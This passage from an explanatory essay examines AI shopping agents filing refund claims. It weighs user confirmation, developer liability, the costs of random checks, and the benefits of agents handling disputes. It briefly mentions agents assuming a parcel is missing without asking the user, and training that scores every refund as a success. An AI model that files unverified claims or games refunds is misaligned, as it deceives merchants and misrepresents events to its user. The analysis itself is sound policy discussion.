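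**Confirmation.** A shop could require the user to state personally that the parcel hasn't arrived. If this restored the $40 of discomfort from the earlier example, c and m would total $42 and the necessary chance of a check would fall from 49% to 29%. The requirement would also catch mistakes by an agent that assumed the parcel was missing without asking. The effect would probably fade if making the statement became routine. A confirmation before a purchase gives the user a chance to notice a bad choice. Retail Today's *Agentic Commerce and the Risk of Increasing Chargebacks* suggests extra verification for expensive or risky orders and a link in the confirmation email to cancel an unwanted one.

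Customers who see poorly, have dementia or can't read the language of the form may find it difficult to confirm a claim, though they might gain the most from an agent that claims for them. A shop could let a relative or carer confirm instead, but it would have to accept that this person may not have been there when the parcel was due. Banning claims by agents would mean these customers had to wait on the phone to claim again.

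**Developer liability.** Developers decide how carefully an agent shops, so making them pay for bad purchases is the most direct way to address lax care. In the earlier example, a developer liable for every bad purchase would save $5 per purchase overall by spending $3 on care. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift some risk to agent platforms by contract, while smaller ones may lack the bargaining power. IETF's *PACT* (2026), an internet standard proposed that September, would require contracts for agents' work to include a liability term.

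Liability could make developers too cautious. They might refuse to buy from new sellers, or drop valid claims that they couldn't prove. Liability also works poorly if the user runs the model on their own computer and there is no company to charge.

### The case for letting agents claim

Agents could prevent many bad disputes. An agent that bought a subscription can tell its user what an unfamiliar $12 charge is before the user calls the bank. Many consumers dispute legitimate charges by mistake, so the potential saving is large. If there is a real problem, the agent can contact the seller first, choose the right category and attach the order, the tracking record and an unaltered photograph, which leaves the seller with less to check.

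Agents could also file valid claims that buyers now abandon. If they filed 600 of these at a shop that already receives 900 honest claims and 100 false ones, the false share would fall from 10% to about 6%. At $10 a check, checking claims at random would then cost more than it saved, at least until more people began to lie. But the shop would owe another $60,000 in refunds, and might shorten its return period for that reason alone.

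No one yet knows whether agents will improve claims in practice. Chargeflow notes that no public data exist on disputes over orders placed by agents. Adobe reported that visits to shopping sites from AI services grew 393% in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents bought anything.

Honest users would benefit most if shops could tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. If sample checks showed that only 2% of an agent's claims were false, a shop could refund that agent's users immediately and concentrate its checks on other claims. Greenwood argues that merchants and agent developers should share data to expose false claims, and that the same data could support consumers with legitimate ones. If shops also told developers which claims had failed a check, developers could use the results in training and would no longer have to score every refund as a success.
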